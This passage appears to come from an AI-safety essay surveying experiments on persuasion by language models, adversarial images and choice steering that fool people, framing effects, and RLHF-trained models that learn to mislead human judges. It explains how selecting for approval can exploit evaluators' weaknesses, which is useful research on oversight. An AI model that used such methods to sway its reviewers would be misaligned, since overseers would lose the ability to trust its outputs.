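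One of the methods was best-of-n selection for persuasiveness. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a person's opinion. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased the opinion shift by 2.3 points among open-source models. A model small enough to run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for selection to help much.

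The fact-checking rated 81 percent of these models' claims as accurate, but the changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate.

| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting replies with the reward model (open-source models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Training on transcripts of successful persuasion (open-source models) | no clear change | +4.9 points |

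The instruction to use facts also lowered accuracy. With it, 62 percent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of everything they tried would shift opinions by 15.9 points and that 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 percent across conditions.

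Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that false claims persuade better than true ones. When they told one large model to invent information, its share of false claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but its persuasiveness did not increase. After adjusting for the total number of claims, they found no sign that having more false ones went with greater persuasion. A plausible explanation is that a model pushed to produce more and more facts starts to make false claims.

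False claims that persuade a judge as well as true ones are already a problem for anyone relying on that judge. Selecting for the judge's approval then does nothing to limit falsehoods or to counter any side effect that makes them more common.

The 2026 experiments support the same conclusion. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Their feeling that they had learned a lot correlated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The experiments did not randomize whether individual claims were true or false, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison between AI and human persuaders. It still suggests that participants were not filtering the claims for accuracy as they read.

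### True and false answers compared

Quiz questions have correct answers, so the judge's conclusion can be right or wrong. An earlier experiment by Francesco Salvi and others, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), measured agreement instead of accuracy. In conversations where the AI could use people's personal data, it was more likely than human persuaders to increase agreement. Participants earned nothing extra for persuading or judging well.

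Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, changed both features. They had 888 people take a quiz of ten two-choice questions for money. Some worked alone, and others could chat with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the assigned answer. The quiz takers knew only that the advice might not be helpful.

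| Correct answers (%) | Persuader argues for the right answer | Persuader argues for the wrong answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Claude | 82.4 | 55.1 | 68.8 |
| With a human persuader | 78.0 | 62.4 | 70.2 |
| Alone | – | – | 70.2 |

Claude helped judges more than the humans did when arguing for the correct answer, and misled them more when arguing for a wrong one. A judge who faces honest and dishonest advocates equally often (last column) does no better than someone who takes the quiz alone.

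This may look as though people can't tell good arguments from bad ones, but they partly could. Let a be the proportion of questions people get right alone. Suppose arguments for the right answer correct a fraction c of the answers that would have been wrong, and arguments for the wrong answer spoil a fraction s of those that would have been right. With an even mix of honest and dishonest arguments, accuracy changes by

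½ · [(1 − a)·c − a·s],

which is positive only if c/s is greater than a/(1 − a).

In this quiz a was 0.702, so true arguments had to be about 2.4 times as effective as false ones for the judge to break even. Claude's true arguments corrected about 41 percent of the wrong answers, and its false arguments overturned about 22 percent of the right ones, a ratio of 1.9. For human persuaders the ratio was almost exactly 2.4. The calculation ignores people who moved away from the answer their persuader recommended, and the difference between 68.8 and 70.2 percent may be chance. True arguments were clearly more effective than false ones, but there were more right answers to overturn than wrong ones to correct. The required ratio is higher for judges who are more accurate to begin with. Someone who would be right 90 percent of the time alone needs true arguments to be nine times as effective as false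 ones.

A follow-up with the model DeepSeek v3 used partly different questions. Participants answered 75.3 percent correctly on their own, 83.6 percent when the model argued for the right answers and 57.8 percent when it argued for the wrong ones. The average of the last two is 70.7 percent, which is lower than their accuracy without the model.

Quiz takers became warier as the quiz went on. Claude's advantage over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question, mainly because its arguments for wrong answers became less persuasive. People who stayed confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it followed its advice 60.5 percent of the time from then on, down from 72.6 percent.

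Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied this kind of learning more closely, with less encouraging results. They wrote 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, which students in a trial run answered correctly 47 percent of the time. Participants answered all 30, then discussed five with an adviser, which was GPT-4.5 in most of the experiments. In one experiment, the adviser was either right in all of the first four conversations or wrong in all four. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer, in which participants had an average confidence of 95 percent.

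Some participants saw the correct answer after every conversation. In this group, an adviser with a perfect record talked 67 percent of people out of their correct answer, while one that had always been wrong persuaded 21 percent. Among participants who didn't see the correct answers, the figures were 38 percent after a perfect record and 48 percent after a record of errors, a difference that may well be due to chance. People could use the adviser's record when they were shown the correct answers, but they didn't work out that record for themselves from four conversations, even though they had resisted the false arguments in those conversations more than others had resisted the true ones.

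Liu and colleagues' quiz takers may have learned more than Jones and colleagues' participants because their quiz was longer and, unlike Jones and colleagues' participants, they were paid for accuracy. Even with feedback, Jones and colleagues' participants had trouble working out why an adviser was wrong. They rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, although the adviser had instructions to mislead.

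To compare true and false claims, Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the adviser's record could not distort the result. The AI persuaded participants 81 percent of the time when it argued for the truth and 71 percent when it argued for a falsehood. Participants who started out 50 percent confident were about as easy to persuade of a falsehood as of the truth, with a gap of about 1 percentage point. Among those who started out 90 percent confident, the gap was about 17 points.

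Confidence is only a partial safeguard, since 45 percent of the answers people gave to these deliberately difficult questions with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. People also tend to consult an AI, or evaluate one, on subjects they do not already know.

Conversation seems to give true answers some advantage, since they had none when the adviser only named an answer without arguing for it. Argument can expose a bad position, and some positions are very hard to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The model assigned to argue for day 5 conceded in 54 percent of its conversations, because the answer is clearly day 9. Across all conversations in which a model had to defend a false answer, it conceded in 8 percent.

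Skilled advocates may be better at hiding such weaknesses. In the last experiment, human advisers succeeded 65 percent of the time with true answers and 33 percent with false ones, while GPT-5 succeeded 78 and 63 percent of the time. True answers therefore had a 32-point advantage with human advisers and a 15-point advantage with GPT-5. The difference between these advantages was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that the advantage of truth shrinks as persuaders improve. Debate protocols are meant to restore that advantage by giving the judge an advocate on each side.

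### Talking people out of false beliefs

The strongest evidence that AI persuasion can improve judgment still comes from work on conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues found that conversations with an AI reduced belief in a conspiracy theory, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and that the reduction was still present two months later. They also report that belief declined in conspiracies that had not come up in the conversation. Such beliefs seem to have persisted at least partly because nobody had offered believers evidence that addressed their particular reasons. Psychologists had often assumed instead that these beliefs meet a psychological need and that evidence can't change them.

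Later work supports the finding. *Just the facts* varied the dialogues in eight ways with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted in most variations. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues also found a reduction, even though these beliefs have a long history and strong ties to identity. Their team included all three of the original researchers, so the study is less independent than a replication by an unrelated team.

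In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton called the original study an important step but doubted that it overturns the older theories. Most participants still believed their conspiracy theory after talking to the chatbot, and he thought the longings that had led them to it remained.

The AI always argued against the conspiracy theories in these experiments, so they show that good evidence moves people but not that bad evidence fails to. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint that tested the opposite case, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, with Costello as first author. It seems, then, that conversation with an AI can push beliefs about conspiracies either way. If so, the good results depend on someone having directed the AI to argue for the truth. A project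 that uses human approval to find out what is true or good can't assume that anyone has done this.

### Fading effects and the freedom to leave

Most of the persuasion in these experiments wore off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The later team contacted its participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations about politics, and 2,782 of them answered. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

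The experiments also remove the easiest defence against an unwanted argument, which is to stop listening. Participants had signed up to answer questions for money, and although they could leave after two exchanges, most stayed for several more. Outside a paid survey, people ignore messages and close windows, and few want to spend fifteen minutes discussing housing policy with an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues think this reluctance may be the most important practical limit on AI persuasion. They cite early work suggesting that the long, fact-heavy conversations that persuade best are also the hardest to bring about. Ordinary political advertising also has small effects. However, studies have not found that telling people an AI wrote a message makes it less persuasive.

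These findings are reassuring about elections but much less so about labelers and auditors. A campaign's effect on opinion has to last until polling day, but a labeler's verdict enters the training data within minutes, so it makes no difference if the labeler changes their mind later. Labelers and auditors also can't decline to read the output, because reading it is their job.

Unlike a voter, an organisation that employs judges can defend itself by setting the terms of the exchange. Limiting the AI to messages of about 55 words, at human speed, removed 4.2 of the AI's roughly 14 points. An organisation could easily impose such a limit on a system under review, but the limit would shut out true claims along with false ones, and a reviewer may need a long explanation.

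### Stronger optimizers and professional judges

None of these experiments involved an optimizer much stronger than the AI systems of early 2026. Most of the persuaders were ordinary commercial models with a paragraph of instructions. The most deliberate optimization against human belief was choosing one reply from 12 to 20 candidates, and a search that small would usually miss a flaw as rare as the one in the worked example. The measured effects are therefore closer to a lower bound on what selection could achieve than to an estimate of it, even if they are larger than they would be in everyday life because the audience was paid and captive.

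The judges were also amateurs. In all these studies, professionals tried to persuade online workers and psychology students, who decided whether to believe them after a few minutes, usually with nothing at stake. Jones and colleagues asked their participants how much they knew about physics, logic and probability. Those who claimed more knowledge answered more questions correctly but were no better at resisting the adviser, whereas people who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat better at it. Only 3 percent of the self-ratings were "advanced", so this result is weak evidence about real experts. A trained reviewer with a week, a library and permission to run tests might catch most of what fooled these judges, or might only take longer to convince.

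## Unusual presentations and unfamiliar situations

People can also misjudge an input that contains no argument. Its appearance or wording may mislead them, or it may describe a situation unlike any they have dealt with. This is easiest to study in vision, because researchers can alter a picture by a measured amount and ask people what they see.

### Pictures altered to fool the viewer

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a probability to each category, such as "cat" or "dog". Anyone with access to the network can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect those probabilities, then nudge every pixel in the direction that favours a wrong category. The most that any pixel value may change, on a scale from 0 to 255, is called ε. Even when ε is so small that the picture looks unchanged, the network often switches its answer.

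Nobody can do this calculation for a brain. But images built to fool several networks often fool another network that the attacker has never had access to. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested whether such images also fool people. They gave ten networks an extra layer that blurred pictures roughly as the eye does, then built each image to fool all ten. Thirty-eight people saw pictures for about 63 milliseconds each and pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. With ε at 32, people could notice the alterations, but someone with unlimited time generally still saw the right animal or vegetable.

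Any added pattern might make a briefly shown picture harder to recognise, so the researchers also tested the same alteration turned upside down, which no longer fitted the picture. Flipped alterations changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5 percent of images, while upright ones succeeded between 57 and 89 percent of the time. Most people also did worse with the upright version than with the flipped one: 22 of 35 on cats and dogs, 16 of 24 on spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 on the vegetables. In another condition, neither available answer was correct. For example, people might see an airplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They picked the category that the alteration favoured more often than chance.

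The effect on people was much smaller than the effect on networks. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes what appears to be the same experiment and reports 4 to 9 percentage points of extra errors. Three further experiments, each with nearly 400 people, had no time limit. Participants compared two almost identical versions of one picture and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat, even if the picture showed an omelette. They still favoured the version that networks rated as more cat-like, by 3 to 5 percentage points above chance in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two. In one of these, participants chose differently from the same pair depending on whether they were asked about cats or trucks, which rules out a simple preference for the sharper image.

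At ε = 2, the smallest alteration tested, people chose the predicted version 52 percent of the time, while a network not used to build the images chose it 85.3 percent of the time. The network's bias was about 18 times as large, measured from the 50 percent expected by chance. People made few mistakes when they had to say what a single altered image showed, even at ε = 16.

In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a talk about these results, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of the researchers, called targeted manipulation of people one of his largest fears about AI in the medium term. I think the results only slightly support that fear. A two-point lean on a question with no right answer shows that human vision shares some of the networks' sensitivities, but not that anyone can use them to change a decision the viewer cares about.

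### A better model of the viewer

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) produced far larger effects by using a "robustified" network to design the alterations. Such a network has been trained on altered images until small alterations no longer fool it, so an attacker has to change features that resemble the ones people use.

The researchers showed pictures to 119 online workers for 200 milliseconds and asked which of nine kinds of animal they had seen. They measured the size of an alteration as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the picture's 150,528 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart. Random alterations of up to 30 don't stop people from recognising a picture, and alterations of that size designed with an ordinary network mostly didn't either.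 Alterations of 30 designed with a robustified network led people to abandon the original category about 90 percent of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular new category, people chose it 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent expected by chance.

It still took an alteration about twice as large to disrupt people's judgments as to disrupt those of comparable robustified networks by the same amount. The alterations were also clearly visible. An alteration of 30 typically changes each colour value by about 20 levels on the 0-to-255 scale, roughly ten times the smallest change in the experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues.

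Some of the answers counted as errors may have been correct. If an optimizer adds enough of a dog's face to a photograph of a crab, someone who reports a dog may be describing the altered picture accurately. Elsayed and colleagues treated hurried viewers' departures from the original label as errors because viewers with unlimited time gave that label. They warned that anyone who wanted to fool unhurried viewers would need better ground truth than human labels. Gaziv and colleagues counted any departure from the original photograph's label as a disruption. They found that varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, as one would expect if the picture's content had changed.

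Even on that reading, a tester who added random noise of size 30 to thousands of photographs would wrongly conclude that human vision was robust to changes of that size. An optimizer with a good enough model of the viewer found exceptions near almost every photograph it started from. These exceptions were presumably far too rare for random testing to find, like the flawed outputs in the earlier worked example.

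Researchers dispute how good the available models of human vision are. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people can often anticipate which label a machine will give to an image designed to fool it. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between human and machine labels was weak and varied across people and images. Agreement fell almost to chance once they controlled for the choice of images and answer options.

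Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested adversarially robust networks more severely. They searched for images on which two such networks confidently disagreed, such as one that the first network classified as a lion and the second as a garbage truck. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for a total of 1,008 images. On images built to make it disagree with another network, each of the four networks predicted individual people's choices 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. The majority choice of other people predicted them 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time.

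People thus stayed fairly consistent on images that an optimizer had selected to make models disagree. This is encouraging for human vision, although agreement between viewers does not prove that they are right about an image that is part lion and part truck. The result also counts against any plan to replace the human judge with a model. It affects how to read the other experiments too, because attackers so far have had to work through networks that match human vision imperfectly. Gaziv and colleagues therefore call their estimates lower bounds. A closer model might reveal more weaknesses, or might show that human vision has few others.

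### Steering choices with a trained adversary

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, attacked people's choices instead of their perception. They first trained a small neural network, the learner model, to predict what people would do next in a simple task. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the adversary, to push the learner model towards a chosen behaviour. They used the adversary on people only after this training. RLHF has much the same structure, with the reward model in place of the learner model.

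In the first task, people repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, and saw a smiling face when they earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would carry a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task, so it could not make one square better overall. The 157 participants still chose the square it favoured 70 percent of the time on average.

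In simulations, the adversary placed rewards on the favoured square when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to look there. For people who tended to alternate, it waited until they had just tried the other square without success, then put a reward on the favoured square as they switched back. These tactics were specific to people. When an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm was run on the model of human choice, the model chose the favoured square only 58.1 percent of the time.

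In the second task, people saw 350 symbols one after another and had to press a key for nine out of ten, but not for the rest. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and received no information about how a particular person was responding. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

In the third task, a person received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest any part with a partner. The investment tripled, and the partner decided how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to play the partner and earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, cut repayments once people had come to trust it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. A second adversary, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, narrowed the gap.

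These were simple tasks with small stakes, and the people choosing squares may not have made an error at all. They responded sensibly to the rewards they saw, but the adversary controlled what they saw. An AI that summarizes evidence for an overseer, or decides which of its results to present first, has some of the same control. Knowing that each result is accurate would not protect the overseer, just as it did not help the participants that every smiling face was genuine.

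The adversary also worked almost as well on people as on the learner model. It steered the model to the favoured square 76.4 percent of the time, about 6 percentage points more than it managed with participants. For tasks this simple, data on the ordinary behaviour of a few hundred people was enough to build a usable model of their weaknesses. Nobody has shown that the same can be done for expert review of long reports.

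### Wording and order

Psychologists found that presentation affects people's choices long before anyone could train an adversarial model. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the first programme. The other group read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the first programme.

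If 200 of the 600 live, 400 die, so both groups seem to have faced the same choice. Because Tversky and Kahneman assigned the wording at random, we can infer that at least 50 percent of people would have switched programmes under the other wording. This is true whichever programme is better. Across the two wordings, people chose the first programme 47 percent of the time and the second 53 percent, so if one programme is the right choice for everybody, they were right at most 53 percent of the time.

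In *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014), the psychologist David Mandel challenged the assumption that the two descriptions in the classic framing problem are equivalent. People may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. The two statements then mean different things, and it is reasonable to respond to them differently. In his experiments, the effect disappeared when the descriptions specified exact numbers. Some of the classic effect may therefore come from reasonable interpretations of an ambiguous sentence, which makes it harder to count framing effects as errors.

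Order effects are harder to explain away. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman studied them among professional philosophers in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). Two of the scenarios involved a runaway trolley about to kill five people. In one, a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a person into its path. Most people judge pushing to be worse, but those who have just condemned pushing are more likely to judge diverting the trolley harshly too, apparently to be consistent.

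The order of the moral scenarios affected philosophers' judgments about as much as it affected those of other academics and of people outside universities. It also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. The order therefore seems to have distorted the principles that people often expect to correct unreliable reactions to individual cases.

Carelessness does not seem to explain the philosophers' answers. In a second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the scenario and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effects of order or wording. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues or who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand.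 A short delay in an online survey is not the same as years of work on a question, but these participants were still unusually well prepared to judge.

An organisation that employs labelers can deal with order effects fairly easily by shuffling which of two candidate answers they see first. This turns the effect into random error, which averaging reduces. Shuffling cannot do the same for wording, because wording is part of the output that the labelers are judging. An optimizer can select the wording they respond to best.

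### When familiar cues separate

Unfamiliar situations are a different source of error, one that careful presentation can't remove. People rarely observe directly what they are trying to judge, so they rely on cues that usually accompany it, such as a confident tone for knowledge or visible distress for need. A cue can be reliable for a lifetime without being part of what makes the judgment correct, and people have little reason to notice this while the cue and the quality occur together. In an unfamiliar case, one may be present without the other, and people will often still judge by the cue.

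For *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation* (1993), William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. Different groups read that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds each year.

| Birds saved | Average payment | Payment per bird |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4.0 cents |
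| 20,000 | $78 | 0.39 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.044 cents |

When the number of birds saved rose a hundredfold, the average payment rose by 10 percent. If payment varies as a power of the number saved, the two end points give an exponent of about 0.02, where an exponent of 1 would mean that people valued every bird equally. Limited budgets would keep the exponent below 1, since few households can turn an $80 payment into an $8,000 one, but they don't explain why people would pay almost the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000.

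*Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) suggests that people who read the question picture a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and that their feelings about this image determine the amount. In ordinary life, the strength of such a feeling is a reasonable guide to what is at stake, because a person who comes across one injured bird, or five, can respond to what they see. But no one has seen 200,000 drowning birds, and readers picture much the same image whichever number is on the page.

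The economist Michael Hanemann questioned this study in *Valuing the Environment Through Contingent Valuation* (1994). The questionnaire also described the birds as a share of the whole population, from "much less than 1 percent" to "about 2 percent", so respondents who attended to these phrases might have thought all three programmes were small. He added that most surveys testing for scale find higher payments for larger benefits. The flat result is therefore an extreme case, but payments that rise with scale can still rise much too slowly.

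Optimizing for these people's approval would create little incentive to save more birds. Saving 200,000 instead of 2,000 would gain $8 per person. A more affecting photograph might well gain more without saving any more birds, which would be a case of causal Goodhart.

### Machery's case against unusual cases

Philosophers construct situations that separate things that normally occur together. In cases named after Edmund Gettier, someone has good reasons for a belief that is true only by luck, and the reader has to decide whether the person knows it. In the trolley scenario, a violent act kills one person but saves several others. Philosophers have used judgments about such cases to support theories of knowledge, morality and personal identity. In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), Edouard Machery argues that most of these judgments are unreliable.

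1. Experiments show that verdicts on many philosophical cases vary with factors that have no bearing on the right answer, such as the order of the cases, their wording, or the culture, age or gender of the person judging.
2. Verdicts that vary in this way are unreliable, because the right answer stays the same while the verdicts change.
3. The features that make these cases hard to judge are common to most philosophical cases, including those that nobody has tested. The cases are unusual, they separate properties that normally occur together, and they mix the relevant facts with distracting details of the story.
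4. People should not rely on a kind of judgment that they have good reason to think unreliable.

Machery concludes that philosophers should suspend judgment about most of the situations that these cases describe.

The experimental evidence has become more favourable to the verdicts in some respects. Machery's own team found broadly similar judgments about a Gettier case in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States. Joshua Knobe, a founder of experimental philosophy, reviewed the field and reached the conclusion in his title, *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (2021). Philosophers' judgments still show order effects, but order is only one of the factors on Machery's list.

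How strongly variation in answers indicates unreliability also depends on the size of the difference. If two groups' answers differ by d percentage points, and the right answer is the same for both, their average accuracy is at most 100 − d/2 percent. For the 50-point difference in the disease problem, the ceiling is 75 percent, which the actual figures lower to 53. A 10-point difference allows for 95 percent accuracy, but accuracy could be much lower, since both groups may share a systematic error.

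Timothy Williamson answered earlier versions of this challenge in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007). On his view, people judge philosophical cases with the abilities they use in everyday life, not with a special faculty. They use the same abilities to decide whether a neighbour knows something or what would have happened if they had missed a train. If so, someone who distrusts verdicts on philosophical cases will struggle to find a principled reason to trust ordinary judgments, and may end up distrusting those on which the experiments rely. Williamson has also argued that philosophers' training may make them better at judging cases than the untrained people in most of the experiments.

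Schwitzgebel and Cushman's findings count against the appeal to training, at least for moral scenarios. Machery lists disturbing features to answer the worry about where to stop. An ability can be reliable in everyday conditions but unreliable on cases with particular features, just as people easily identify ordinary photographs of crabs but misidentify altered ones. This seems right to me, but it makes the argument only as strong as the evidence that those features cause the errors, which is weaker than the evidence that verdicts vary.

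Herman Cappelen denies that philosophers depend on such verdicts in the way the critics assume. In *Philosophy Without Intuitions* (2012), he examines well-known thought experiments and finds that their inventors generally give arguments for their verdicts. Flaws in people's immediate reactions would then do little to undermine the conclusions, which rest on those arguments. Machery replies that he is challenging the judgment about the case, whatever its psychological origin, and that the arguments often come after a verdict that most readers had already accepted.

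Cappelen's defence helps AI developers less than it helps philosophers, because a labeler choosing between two outputs usually gives no argument that someone else could check.

### Wei Dai on human values under distributional shift

Philosophers can follow Machery's advice fairly easily, because they can leave a question open for a long time. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, is concerned with situations in which AI systems will act on human values whether or not people are ready to judge. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), he starts by observing that machine-learned systems tend to fail on adversarial examples and, more generally, under distributional shift, when their inputs differ from those they were trained on. He sees no reason to expect human value functions, meaning whatever in people evaluates outcomes, to be exempt.

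The first of his two problems is that even an AI trying to help could trigger such failures by accident. It could give people power or new options so quickly that their moral development fails to keep up, and their values give more or less random answers. While trying to discover what people like best, it would in effect be searching for adversarial examples to their values. If someone asked it for a moral argument, it might also produce one that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

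The second problem is deliberate manipulation by AI systems that serve somebody else. Dai thinks the attacker has an advantage because an AI can easily measure whether a person has adopted the values it was promoting, and so can learn to succeed. A defending AI needs to separate manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a measurable definition of the difference. The reward model for persuasiveness described earlier illustrates the attacker's side.

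In a companion post, *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* (2018), Dai argues that alignment researchers should ask whether a design makes human weaknesses worse and whether AI could help people correct them, for example by supporting moral and philosophical reflection. Researchers often assume that humans are the safe part of a system and try to show that adding AI keeps the whole system safe, but Dai says they should not start from that assumption.

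In the discussion that followed, one alignment researcher asked what the comparison with machine learning added, since hardly anyone denies that people behave badly on some inputs. Dai replied that it had changed his estimate of how common such inputs are. He had thought of human failures as something like software bugs, which appear in rare edge cases, but now thought that people may behave sensibly only within a small, poorly defined region of inputs and badly outside it.

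Another participant thought the analogy was weaker than it seemed. The altered images that fool a classifier are extremely close to its training images, while explicit human reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the one humans evolved in. This participant was willing to believe people's quick, intuitive value judgments would be badly wrong outside familiar environments, but saw no obvious reason to think the same of conclusions people reach through explicit reasoning.

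Dai accepted part of this. He thought explicit reasoning might reach correct judgments given enough time and friendly company, though perhaps only for the small fraction of people who are especially good at it. He also agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, leaving a person confused when the two conflict. But he argued that both can err in the same direction, and that a person can be confident enough in one to override the other. He suggested that the check often protects people from other people, cited cults and Nazism as cases where it had failed, and doubted that it would work against much stronger optimization.

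The image experiments partly support both sides. Unhurried viewers resisted alterations that fooled hurried ones, as one would expect if slower processing acts as a safeguard, and the smallest alterations had little effect on people. But Gaziv and colleagues found large effects once they had a better model of the viewer, and reflection did little to protect the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman studied. Explicit reasoning has an impressive historical record mainly in science and engineering, where experiments and collapsed bridges expose mistakes. It is much harder to say how well reasoning about values has generalized, because nothing comparable corrects it.

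### Errors without an answer key

When a classifier calls a bear a truck, people can check the answer against the actual bear. One participant in the same discussion asked how a person's values could be mistaken in this way if those values are themselves the standard that an AI is supposed to meet. Dai had no formal answer, but his intuition was that if someone's values behave randomly outside a small region, it would be wrong to treat the random part as what the person really values and then maximize it.

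The payments for birds can be interpreted in two ways. People may care about each bird and fail to multiply, in which case $88 for 200,000 birds is an error that they would want someone to correct. Or they may be paying to express concern about oil pollution, in which case a flat payment is accurate and an economist who reads it as a price per bird would be mistaken. The survey answers are the same either way, so an AI that learned from them could not tell which interpretation was right.

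Consistency tests can detect some errors in judgment even when the right answer is unknown. If someone's choice changes with wording they agree is irrelevant, at least one of their choices departs from their own standards. The disease problem and the trolley studies can reveal a fault this way without settling what anyone should do. However, a judge who is consistently wrong would pass all such tests, and consistent error is the main concern on unfamiliar cases.

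Elsayed and colleagues took the unhurried viewer's answer as the truth about what an image showed. The counterpart for values is the verdict a person would reach after reflection, a form of the idealized judgment discussed later, though it is not obvious that reflection is always the better guide. In the case of the birds, most people would probably trust arithmetic over their first reaction. A reader of Dai's companion post, by contrast, saw instincts as the safety check when reflection goes astray. In that reader's example, a grand theory of society may imply that a whole class of people has to die to bring about a golden age, and the gut feeling against killing so many people stops the reasoner.

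## What happens when models are trained on human approval

The researchers who altered images and trained adversaries wanted people to make mistakes, while developers who train a model on human approval want better answers. In the worked example, selecting for approval favoured any bad outputs that won approval, regardless of intentions. Several experiments have tested whether ordinary training also favours bad outputs that real judges approve.

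### More convincing, but no more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks with known answers. In the first, from the QuALITY dataset, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Several people with no time limit had already established the right answer. In the second, from the APPS collection of programming problems, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every official test (34 on average).

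The training included no instruction to deceive anyone. For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models. They trained a general one on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models, and a task-specific one on people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions. For the programs, they imitated a hurried reviewer. Reviewers in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest official tests.

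People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
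|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares how convincing the two wrong outputs for each problem were. With the task-specific reward model, judges were wrong 58.5 percent of the time on questions with two options, more often than if they had guessed at random.

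Judges put in at least as much effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the questions before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). Depending on the setting, 71 to 90 percent of judges made more errors when evaluating the trained model.

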